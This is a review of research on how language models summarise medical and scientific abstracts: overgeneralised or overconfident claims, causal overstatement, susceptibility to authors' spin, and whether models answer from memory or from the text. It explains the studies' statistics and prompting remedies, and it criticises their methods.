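| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
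| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

These counts are totals, so a summary that narrowed its source could cancel out one that broadened it, but narrowing was rare. With the plain request, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed two.

The models had a lot of room to broaden the medical abstracts, because only 20 of these already had generalised conclusions, compared with 88 of the other 100 abstracts. In the older models' summaries, the most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one. Changes from description to advice appeared in at most 5% of these summaries, and the reverse was about as common.

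In one of the generic claims, Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the abstract, two specific weekly doses did better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. The summary left out the doses, the duration, the comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, all of which a prescriber would want to know.

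Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The results for the plain request are mixed. ChatGPT-4o broadened more than GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.3 broadened more than Llama 2, and Claude's count rose from 19 to 31 to 40 across successive versions. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 had lower counts than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable answers, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

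Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is weak reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose count of 40 was almost the same as the 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralised. The two results fell on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.064 for Claude and p = 0.047 for ChatGPT). Neither meets the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that they set to allow for running several analyses.

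### What the odds ratios mean

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For the original medical abstracts, 20% of which had generalised conclusions, the odds were

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

For Llama 3.3's summaries, at 89%, they were

0.89 / 0.11 ≈ 8.09.

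The odds ratio is 8.09 / 0.25, or about 32, but the frequency rose only about 4.5-fold, from 20% to 89%. A 32-fold rise from 20% would give 640%, which is impossible. The two measures nearly agree when an event is rare (a rise from 1% to 2% has an odds ratio of 2.02), but they differ widely when it is common, as here.

The published odds ratio for Llama 3.3 is higher still, at about 39. It comes from a regression that accounts for the source abstract, prompt and temperature setting, so it may differ from one calculated from the raw percentages. When Peters and Chin-Yee write that summaries were some number of "times more likely" to generalise, that number is an odds ratio.

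The same caution applies to their best-known figure, which compares the models with human experts. For the 100 full articles, they collected summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise new research for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If a quarter of the experts' summaries had such conclusions, the models' share would be about 62%, or about two and a half times the experts' share.

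That figure also averages over very different models. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The regression results imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. As Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, the experts may also not be typical human summarisers, since a university press office has more reason to exaggerate. Even clinical guidelines can depart from their sources. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found that 27.2% of the statements in selected diabetes guidelines differed in causal strength from the studies they cited.

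### Whether broader wording is a mistake

In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the test counts every inference beyond the abstract as an error. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, whereas people often read a summary to find out what a result means. Authors routinely generalise much further in a paper's discussion section than in its abstract, and science depends on their doing so. Grawitch concludes that the test measures how closely a summary keeps to a text but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

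Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalisation is essential to science when the evidence warrants it, and that generics can make findings easier to understand. They did not judge whether any particular claim was warranted. They used the source as the standard because someone who asks only for a summary of a text is asking what the text claims, and its authors may have held back from a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

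That reason is convincing when the request is to summarise one study, even if other trials would justify calling dulaglutide safe and effective. The results for full articles also make it less likely that the models were only writing the way authors do in discussion sections, because the models' summaries still had 6.72 times the articles' own odds of containing a generalised conclusion. The expert summaries show that a summary can be short without making broader claims.

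Grawitch makes a stronger argument about how serious the changes are. The coding scores a summary that only moves a result into the present tense the same as one that drops the dose and adds a claim of safety. The percentages therefore measure how often the wording became broader, and a smaller, unknown share of those summaries would have misled anyone.

How much a change of tense matters depends partly on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".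 The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each.

Across all groups, including the models, past-tense claims scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged claims 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but they suggest that a summary in the present tense gives readers a broader impression of the finding. Past-tense claims scored slightly higher than generics for credibility, and hedged claims scored lower.

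The groups also interpreted the same generics differently. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower for how widely they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. A doctor checking a model's summary might therefore approve a sentence that a patient will take to apply to more people than the doctor does. As Peters and colleagues point out, the models' ratings do not show what the models "believe". The ratings are also only indirect evidence about why a model writes generics.

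The survey's last question was how best to report a treatment's moderate, statistically significant effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense, and 6% chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, while DeepSeek chose the "study suggests" version in 56%. Under the 2025 coding, that version would still count as generalised, as Llama 3.3's hedged sentence about blood clots did. A summary that used the wording most people preferred would therefore be coded as an overgeneralisation if the source had used the past tense, which gives Grawitch's objection some support.

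### Lost hedges

A summary can also keep a claim's scope but make it sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

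Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from various sciences or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each result with its source and judged which sounded more certain. It made every comparison twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the text it saw first.

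The models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 75% of the sentences they rewrote, depending on the model and the task. Most of them raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Writing in news style increased the rate of change, most of all for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which went from 48% when paraphrasing a finding to 75% when writing for a newspaper. In such rewrites, phrases like "scientists have discovered" replaced more careful wording. But in four of the five models, simplifying the radiology sentences for patients changed their certainty less often than paraphrasing did.

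The errors can also build up when one model's output becomes another's source. Belem and colleagues found that Claude had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. They did not test abstracts, but an abstract goes through a similar chain when it is summarized, reported in the news and then used in a chatbot's answer.

All of these results depend on judgements of certainty, and people often disagree about those. When 129 people compared pairs of texts, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement somewhat better than a typical individual did. The overall tendency towards greater certainty is therefore more reliable than the judgement of any single sentence.

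### Temperature as a remedy

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is, and at 0 the model almost always takes the most probable token. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 of their summaries of abstracts at temperature 0 and found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 had such conclusions, about 19% would have them at 0. They recommend temperature 0 for important work, although ordinary chatbot users often cannot change the setting.

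Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. When their models always chose the most probable token, which is in effect temperature 0, sentences changed in certainty more often than under ordinary settings, mainly because more became too certain. The two results are compatible because one concerns how many people a claim covers and the other how certain it sounds, and the models and texts also differed. But lowering the temperature to prevent broad claims may make claims sound more certain, so it is not a dependable remedy for overstatement in general.

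### Asking for accuracy

In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The largest change was in DeepSeek's summaries of medical abstracts, where the count rose from 46 to 87. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell, from 31 to 24. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

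Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant then think of one. Summary length could also explain the result. A summary counted as generalised if it contained even one broad sentence, and their regressions did not control for length. If the accuracy instruction led models to write more, they had more chances to include such a sentence. Either way, the result applies to one wording of the instruction, so it gives no reason to expect every instruction about faithfulness to backfire.

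### Added causes and the request for caution

Isch, Dörr and colleagues tested causal wording directly in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They chose social science articles based only on cross-sectional data. Nearly half of the articles already used causal language in the title or abstract. The results below come from an account of the paper by the news site Silicon Canals.

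In the first experiment, 887 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree each read one of 28 abstracts in one of four versions and summarised it in their own words. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 the same material. Software then classified each summary as causal or not.

| Version of the abstract | Causal summaries by people | Causal summaries by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
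| Rewritten to report only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, with a note that the design could not establish a cause | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with the note and feedback on problems of interpretation | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The rewritten version best shows what a model adds, because it had no causal wording to copy. GPT-4.1 still produced a causal summary about nine times in ten, and people did so about half the time. This suggests that careful wording in an abstract does little by itself to prevent causal summaries. The note helped GPT-4.1 much more than the rewriting did, while the rewriting helped people more. Silicon Canals reports that the researchers warn against using the results to rank people against models.

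A second experiment tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four prompts and 100 articles each. When prompted for plain language at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, or for the study's real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. With a prompt for caution, causal wording fell in every model except GPT-4.1 and averaged 5.0% across all five. Summaries based on the full text were no better or worse than those based on the abstract.

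*When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an October 2026 article from the researchers' own school, the Annenberg School for Communication, likewise reports that some prompts reduced causal overstatement below its level in the abstracts. Patients and journalists have good reason to make the requests that worsened overstatement. The research group also warns on a University of Pennsylvania project page, *Narrative License*, that a model's summary of the same paper can shift with the user's attitudes and beliefs, but gives no figures.

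### "Be accurate" and "be cautious"

The studies measured different things, so their combined results don't establish that users should ask for caution and avoid asking for accuracy. The table applies the studies' criteria to invented summaries of the coffee study.

| Summary | Broad claim, for Peters and Chin-Yee | Unhedged causal claim, for Isch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In this cohort, coffee drinkers developed less diabetes | No | No |
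| Coffee drinking is associated with less diabetes | Yes | No |
| Coffee lowered the rate of diabetes in this cohort | No | Yes |
| Coffee may lower the rate of diabetes | Yes | No |

A model could satisfy a request for caution by adding "may" to every causal verb without making its summaries any narrower. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count causal claims separately, so the accuracy instruction might have reduced them while increasing generics. The two studies also had no models in common, and one used medical abstracts while the other used social science.

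"Be cautious" has one likely advantage over "be accurate" because it tells the model in which direction to change its wording. "Be accurate" leaves open what would count as inaccurate, and a generic statement can be true. A more specific instruction could tell the model to keep the past tense, the study population and the size of the effect, and to say whether the study design can establish a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in the use of the past tense, but they did not test this.

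Later models may also respond differently to a request for accuracy. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT, and counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. When asked only to polish, the models added almost none. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra qualified claims more than any other model. Its revisions of paragraphs that analysed results averaged 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When asked instead for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it had for peer review, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added just as many as they had for peer review.

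Liao and colleagues tested models on revising paragraphs rather than summarising abstracts, and did not use medical texts. Their results still make it risky to assume that asking for accuracy will broaden claims in late-2026 models, as it did in most models from 2024 and early 2025. In a trial he calls anecdotal, Grawitch used the three original prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same broad claims.

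Extra caution can also make a summary harder to read. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. The authors had overstated most of the claims that the model withdrew outright, but most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information. In a small study, human readers found such revisions harder to read. A medical summary with a reservation in every sentence could be similarly hard to read, and a reader might miss the one reservation that matters, such as the fact that nobody assigned the participants to drink coffee.

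## Repeating the authors' own overstatement

A model that repeats an abstract accurately can still mislead if the abstract contains spin, meaning that the authors overstate their own results. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports that had measured spin in trials, observational studies, diagnostic studies or systematic reviews.

Spin is easiest to recognise in a trial whose primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure, shows no statistically significant difference between treatments. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, cite manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. Some authors leave out the disappointing outcome or emphasise a better one. Others draw causal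 or general conclusions that their data don't justify, the same errors that models made in the summaries discussed in the previous section.

### Two abstracts of one breast cancer trial

For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) collected published abstracts of cancer trials that had a non-significant primary outcome and a spun conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 of these pairs to language models. One pair describes a trial of 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. Boutron and colleagues replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers' prior knowledge of the drugs would not influence them.

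| | Original, with spin | Rewritten, without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression | A "as effective as" B; hazard ratio 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14) | A "not more effective than" B; same figures |
| Share of tumours responding | 17.5% with both drugs | Same |
| Duration of response | Significantly longer with A | Same |
| Response or stable disease for at least 24 weeks | 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B (not significant) | Left out |
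| Time to treatment failure | Left out | No significant difference |
| Deaths | Left out | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Conclusion | A at least as effective as B, and an additional treatment option | A not more effective than B |

The hazard ratio means that the cancer progressed at an 8% lower rate with A. The interval runs from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one, so the trial did not establish which drug was better. "At least as effective" overstates the result, because A could be somewhat worse. A model that repeated this conclusion would reflect the authors' words accurately but still mislead anyone who did not look at the interval.

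The phrase "not more effective" in the rewritten conclusion fairly reports that the trial found no significant advantage for A. But a reader could take it as proof that A has no advantage, and the interval does not rule out a worthwhile one.

### How clinicians responded

Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians then rated from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate.

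Those who read spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 versus 5.1). They apparently noticed that something was wrong but still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

### Recognising spin and being swayed by it

Yun and colleagues tested 22 models released before February 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, several versions of Llama and some specialised biomedical models. The models first had to say whether each of the 60 abstracts contained spin. The prompt defined spin and gave two examples: emphasis on a secondary outcome and emphasis on a subgroup of patients.

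The models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Some models scored about 50% because they gave the same answer for every abstract. The biomedical models averaged 63%, slightly below the general-purpose open models.

A fuller prompt may help. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, then tested the model on 60 abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' study. The model read each abstract four times. It classified 95.8% of the readings correctly and caught every abstract with spin, but it also flagged about 9% of the readings of abstracts without spin. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals. If its error rates were the same there, about 39%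 of those abstracts would actually contain spin.

In the second task, Yun and colleagues asked the models the same question about benefit that the clinicians had answered, using a separate prompt for each abstract. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Every model showed a larger gap than the clinicians, ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B.

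Being able to detect spin did not stop models from being influenced by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified almost every abstract correctly but still rated treatments 2.50 points higher in the spun versions. GPT-4o Mini rated them 3.57 points higher. The models in Okumura's test likewise left out objections that they could list when asked. So someone who asks only whether a treatment helps can't count on a model to take spin into account, even if it could identify the spin when asked.

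### What the gap measures

Yun and colleagues conclude that the models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians. The gap between the models' ratings of the spun and neutral abstracts is good evidence that the ratings depended heavily on which version they read. It does not by itself show that the models overrated the spun version, because a low rating for the neutral version would widen the gap just as much. The neutral abstracts often end by stating that the treatment was not more effective, and a model could give a low rating based on that sentence alone.

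Absolute scores would help tell these explanations apart, but Yun and colleagues report the models' averages only as differences. The table shows two of the many pairs of averages that would produce the same gap.

| | With spin | Without spin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, measured | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| Models, if they matched the clinicians on neutral abstracts | about 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.38 |
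| Models, if they matched the clinicians on spun abstracts | 3.6 | about 0.2 | 3.38 |

The last row would require ratings close to zero for nearly every neutral abstract, which seems unlikely and, for some models, is impossible. No rating can be below 0, so a model's average for spun abstracts must be at least as large as its gap. Seven of the 22 models had gaps of 3.90 or more, so they must have rated the spun abstracts above the clinicians' 3.6. The published averages are not enough to tell whether the other 15 did too.

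Yun and colleagues print only one pair of absolute scores, which also suggests overrating. For a trial of an addition to colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, GPT-4o Mini gave the spun abstract 7 and the neutral one 3. But this pair comes from a single model and was chosen to illustrate the prompts.

The two versions also emphasise different results. The printed extract of the spun version highlights women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the addition raised detection from 11.4% to 14.4% (one-sided p = 0.035). The neutral extract gives the figures for all the women, 19.9% and 21.8% (p = 0.143). Part of the difference between 7 and 3 could therefore be due to the numbers rather than the favourable wording.

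The right rating is also unclear. The question was whether treatment A "would be beneficial to patients", and a cancer drug that works about as well as an existing one may well be beneficial. The clinicians' averages provide a comparison, but nobody established that 2.9 was correct.

The models' average gap looks less unusual beside results from patients and caregivers. Boutron's later *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* tested them with health news stories. For stories about later-stage randomised trials, participants rated the benefit at 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without, a gap of 2.3 points. The comparison is loose because news stories are not abstracts.

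Physicians may also resist an overstated conclusion better when they can see the main result. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with 567 Japanese primary care physicians. The researchers added the primary results to any abstract that had not reported them properly. They concluded that, with those results available, physicians judged the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated. But 127 of the 286 who read an overstated conclusion rated its validity at 5 or more out of 10. Yun and colleagues did not report separate results for abstracts that gave the primary result clearly, like the breast cancer one, and abstracts that obscured it.

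### Prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to narrow the gap. They gave the model the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier answer to that question, or asked it to check for spin and then rate the benefit in the same response. The figures below are the average differences between ratings of spun and neutral abstracts.

| Prompt | All 22 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o Mini | AlpaCare 7B |
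|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about benefit only | 3.38 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 6.05 |
| With the model's own label | 2.59 | 1.63 | 2.27 | 4.33 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Check for spin, then rate | 1.14 | 0.87 | 1.33 | −1.29 |

Checking first worked best on average, and it needs no expert label. In the colposcopy example, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun abstract from 7 to 4 and of the neutral one from 3 to 2.

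All three prompts also told the model to treat an abstract with spin more sceptically, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noticing spin from that of being instructed to mark it down. The gap can also shrink without the model reading any better. A model that answered 5 every time would have no gap, and AlpaCare's negative figure means it ended up rating the spun abstracts lower than the neutral ones.

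Human readers can overcorrect too. In Tsujimoto and colleagues' study, physicians who had led clinical research were better at spotting overstated conclusions but also more likely to give sound conclusions low ratings.

In a later version of the paper, Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. Average detection accuracy fell to 60%, and the gap in rated benefit was 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced the gap to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Checking first helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts. The starting gap was also smaller than with the cancer abstracts, which may be because GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. No clinicians rated these abstracts for comparison.

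### Spin in plain-language summaries

For the third task, the 22 models summarised each cancer abstract in language a ten-year-old could understand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini then rated the treatment from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47 and 3.59 points higher, respectively, when the original abstract had spin, almost the same as the differences of 2.50 and 3.57 when they read the abstracts themselves. Simplifying the text evidently did not remove what the two models were responding to.

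Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a spun and a neutral abstract of a trial in children with leukaemia. Its summary of the spun abstract said that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived", and a few sentences later that using it was "a good thing for survival". Its summary of the neutral abstract said that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine. A parent who read the first summary would get two incompatible answers about survival.

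No human readers rated the summaries, and both judges were sensitive to spin. Their ratings show that a difference remained after simplification, but they do not measure how strongly it would affect a patient. Yun and colleagues also leave open whether the models made the spin worse.

### Comparing the conclusion with the whole abstract

A model's tendency to accept a conclusion can also help detect spin. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), Koechli and colleagues asked models whether cancer trials had met their primary endpoint, or primary outcome. They gave the models either the conclusion alone or progressively more of the abstract. If a model classified a trial as positive from the conclusion but negative from the whole abstract, the conclusion might have been misleading.

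The test used 250 trials from seven major journals. Each trial had two groups and one primary endpoint. Two of the researchers had classified 146 trials as positive and 104 as negative. Of the three models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1), o1 was the most accurate, with 92% accuracy when given only the conclusion and 97% when given the title and full abstract.

o1 classified ten negative trials as positive only when it was given the conclusion alone. Six of those conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary endpoints without distinguishing them. The other two conclusions correctly named the better treatment, and o1 misclassified the trials because it did not recognize that treatment as the control.

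For comparison, one of the researchers looked at ten randomly chosen trials that o1 had correctly called negative. Seven had conclusions that plainly reported the negative result or mentioned no other result, and only one replaced it with a favourable subgroup result. The method therefore seems useful for flagging conclusions for an editor to check, though ten trials are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate. Nobody labelled all 250 trials for spin, so the number of spun conclusions the method missed is also unknown. The method would miss any abstract that misled the model throughout, and any spun conclusion that did not mislead it.

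The 97% accuracy qualifies the findings of Yun and colleagues. A model asked whether a trial met its primary endpoint has a definite fact to look for, whereas the question "would this benefit patients?" leaves more room for the authors' tone to influence the answer. The trials also differed, since Koechli and colleagues did not select theirs for spin. Koechli and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the abstracts in training. The next section describes a later test of this possibility on the same trials.

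Readers can detect some spin only if they know what the trial originally planned to measure. Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether small open models could tell if a reported outcome matched the planned one. For example, if the plan was to measure pain severity and the knee's range of motion, a report on "pain" alone does not match. A majority vote of three models did best, with correct answers for 90% of 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes. Always answering "different" would have been correct for about 79%. Older language models trained specifically for the task had done better at identifying matches on a similar set of pairs.

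### Stronger claims in abstracts than in discussions

An abstract can also sound more certain than the rest of the paper without any spin that a reviewer would flag. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

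The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the eight journals: *Agronomy*, *Electronics*, *Fractal and Fractional* (a mathematics journal), *Healthcare*, *Molecules* and *Sustainability*. The humanities and social sciences journals showed little difference between sections. *Healthcare*, the closest of the eight to medicine, supplied 2,955 articles and was one of the journals in which the claim was strongest in the abstract. A model that copied the certainty of such an abstract would sound surer than the authors did in their discussion.

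All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and no human readers checked the scores. Thelwall argues that a check was unnecessary because the aim was to learn how a language model would interpret the text. But GPT-OSS was given all three sections together and scored each one, which differs from answering a question from the abstract alone. The scores also do not establish which section matched the evidence.

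Thelwall sees the results as a reason to let models read full articles. That would give them the more careful discussion, but also the conclusions, which in some journals made even stronger claims than the abstract. Access to the full text also did not reduce causal overstatement in the experiments by Isch, Dörr and colleagues.

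## Prior knowledge against the text of the abstract

The cancer trials that Koechli and colleagues used appeared in journals between 2005 and 2023, so the models' training data may have included the abstracts, or news and guidelines that discussed the trials. A model can be right about a well-known trial without using the text it has been given, and nobody would notice until the text reported something unexpected.

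### Removing and altering the text

Researchers test whether a model is using the abstract or its memory by changing the text it receives. If they remove the results and the model still does better than chance, it must have another source of information. If they reverse the results, producing a counterfactual abstract, only a model that relies on the text will change its answer. For example, a counterfactual version of the coffee abstract could report a higher rate of diabetes among coffee drinkers, with a hazard ratio of 1.22. A model that still answered "lower" would not be answering from the text.

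Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) built an early version of this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They edited a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and a model asked whom the country had fought still answered "Germany". They measured such behaviour with a memorisation ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of edited passages for which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share for which it gives the substituted one. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. A ratio of 0 means that the model never reverts to the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means that it never adopts the new one. One of their models, trained on questions about news, gave the original answer for up to 75% of edited passages. It was far smaller than today's models, so the method has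 lasted better than the number.

A model can give a study's result without reading it in the abstract, either by remembering the paper or by predicting the result from the study's background and methods. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) paired real abstracts with versions whose results they had changed. The 15 models chose the real one 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for human experts. A standard check found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they received only the sentences that differed, so they were using the rest of the abstract to judge which result was more likely.

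Koyun (2026) found something similar in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* Claude Sonnet 5 read the registered plans of clinical trials and predicted the difference in outcome between the treatment and comparison groups. Its squared error was 57% smaller than the error from always guessing the average effect, and still 46% smaller when Koyun withheld the treatment's name and description. The rest of a plan often contains clues to the type of drug, and Koyun could not rule out that the model had seen some of the results.

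Asking a model what it remembers does not help much. In a test reported in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it then gave was close to the published one.

### Reversing the results of 250 cancer trials

Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) applied both methods in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They reused the 250 trials from Koechli and colleagues' study of spin. Of these, 146 had met their primary endpoint (positive) and 104 had not (negative). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer with one word, "positive" or "negative".

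Each trial came in five forms. The first was the title and abstract, the second was the title alone, and the third was only the paper's digital object identifier (DOI), a registration code that contains no information about the result. The researchers made the fourth by reversing the reported outcome with as few edits as possible. The fifth added the real DOI to the reversed text to cue the model to the original paper. The correct answer for the last two forms was the opposite of what the trial had found.

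| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed title and abstract, with original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models did well from titles alone, since always answering "positive" would have been right for only 58.4% of the original trials. Few titles can have revealed the result, because the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 when they reversed the outcomes. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" for the rest would have reached at most 64%. The models must also have used other clues in the titles, recognised some trials, or predicted results from the treatment and disease. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed.

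Given a trial's DOI, Gemini answered "positive" for 55% of the positive trials and 25% of the negative ones. GPT-5.2 (76% and 45%) and Claude (63% and 37%) showed a similar difference, whereas a model with no information would answer "positive" about equally often for both groups. The difference is less clear in the accuracy figures, where the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude run from 57% to 69% and include the 58.4% for always answering "positive". This doesn't prove that the models remembered the trials, because a DOI can reveal the journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest testing this by swapping DOIs between trials, but they did not do so.

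When the models were given an abstract, their answers almost always followed it. Repeating the original results from memory would have scored 0% on the reversed abstracts, and always answering "positive" would have scored 41.6%. The models scored 96% to 99%. With the original DOI added, Claude missed about two more of the 104 trials whose reported results the researchers had changed from negative to positive, and Gemini missed about four more. Differences that small could be due to chance, since a model's answers can vary between runs.

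The title and DOI results show that these models had some outside information about the trials, yet their answers followed the abstract when the two conflicted. That makes it hard to defend a general claim that language models ignore the abstract and recite what they learned in training.

### Why a stated endpoint is an easy case

The task was undemanding, though. The researchers edited both the results and the conclusions of every abstract, so the reversed outcome appeared at least twice, usually in plain words. The model did not have to report the size of an effect, the population or the strength of the evidence, which is where the errors described in earlier sections occurred. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the reversed abstracts than on the originals, perhaps because the edited sentences stated the outcome more clearly. The reversed results were also believable, because trials of cancer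 drugs often fail.

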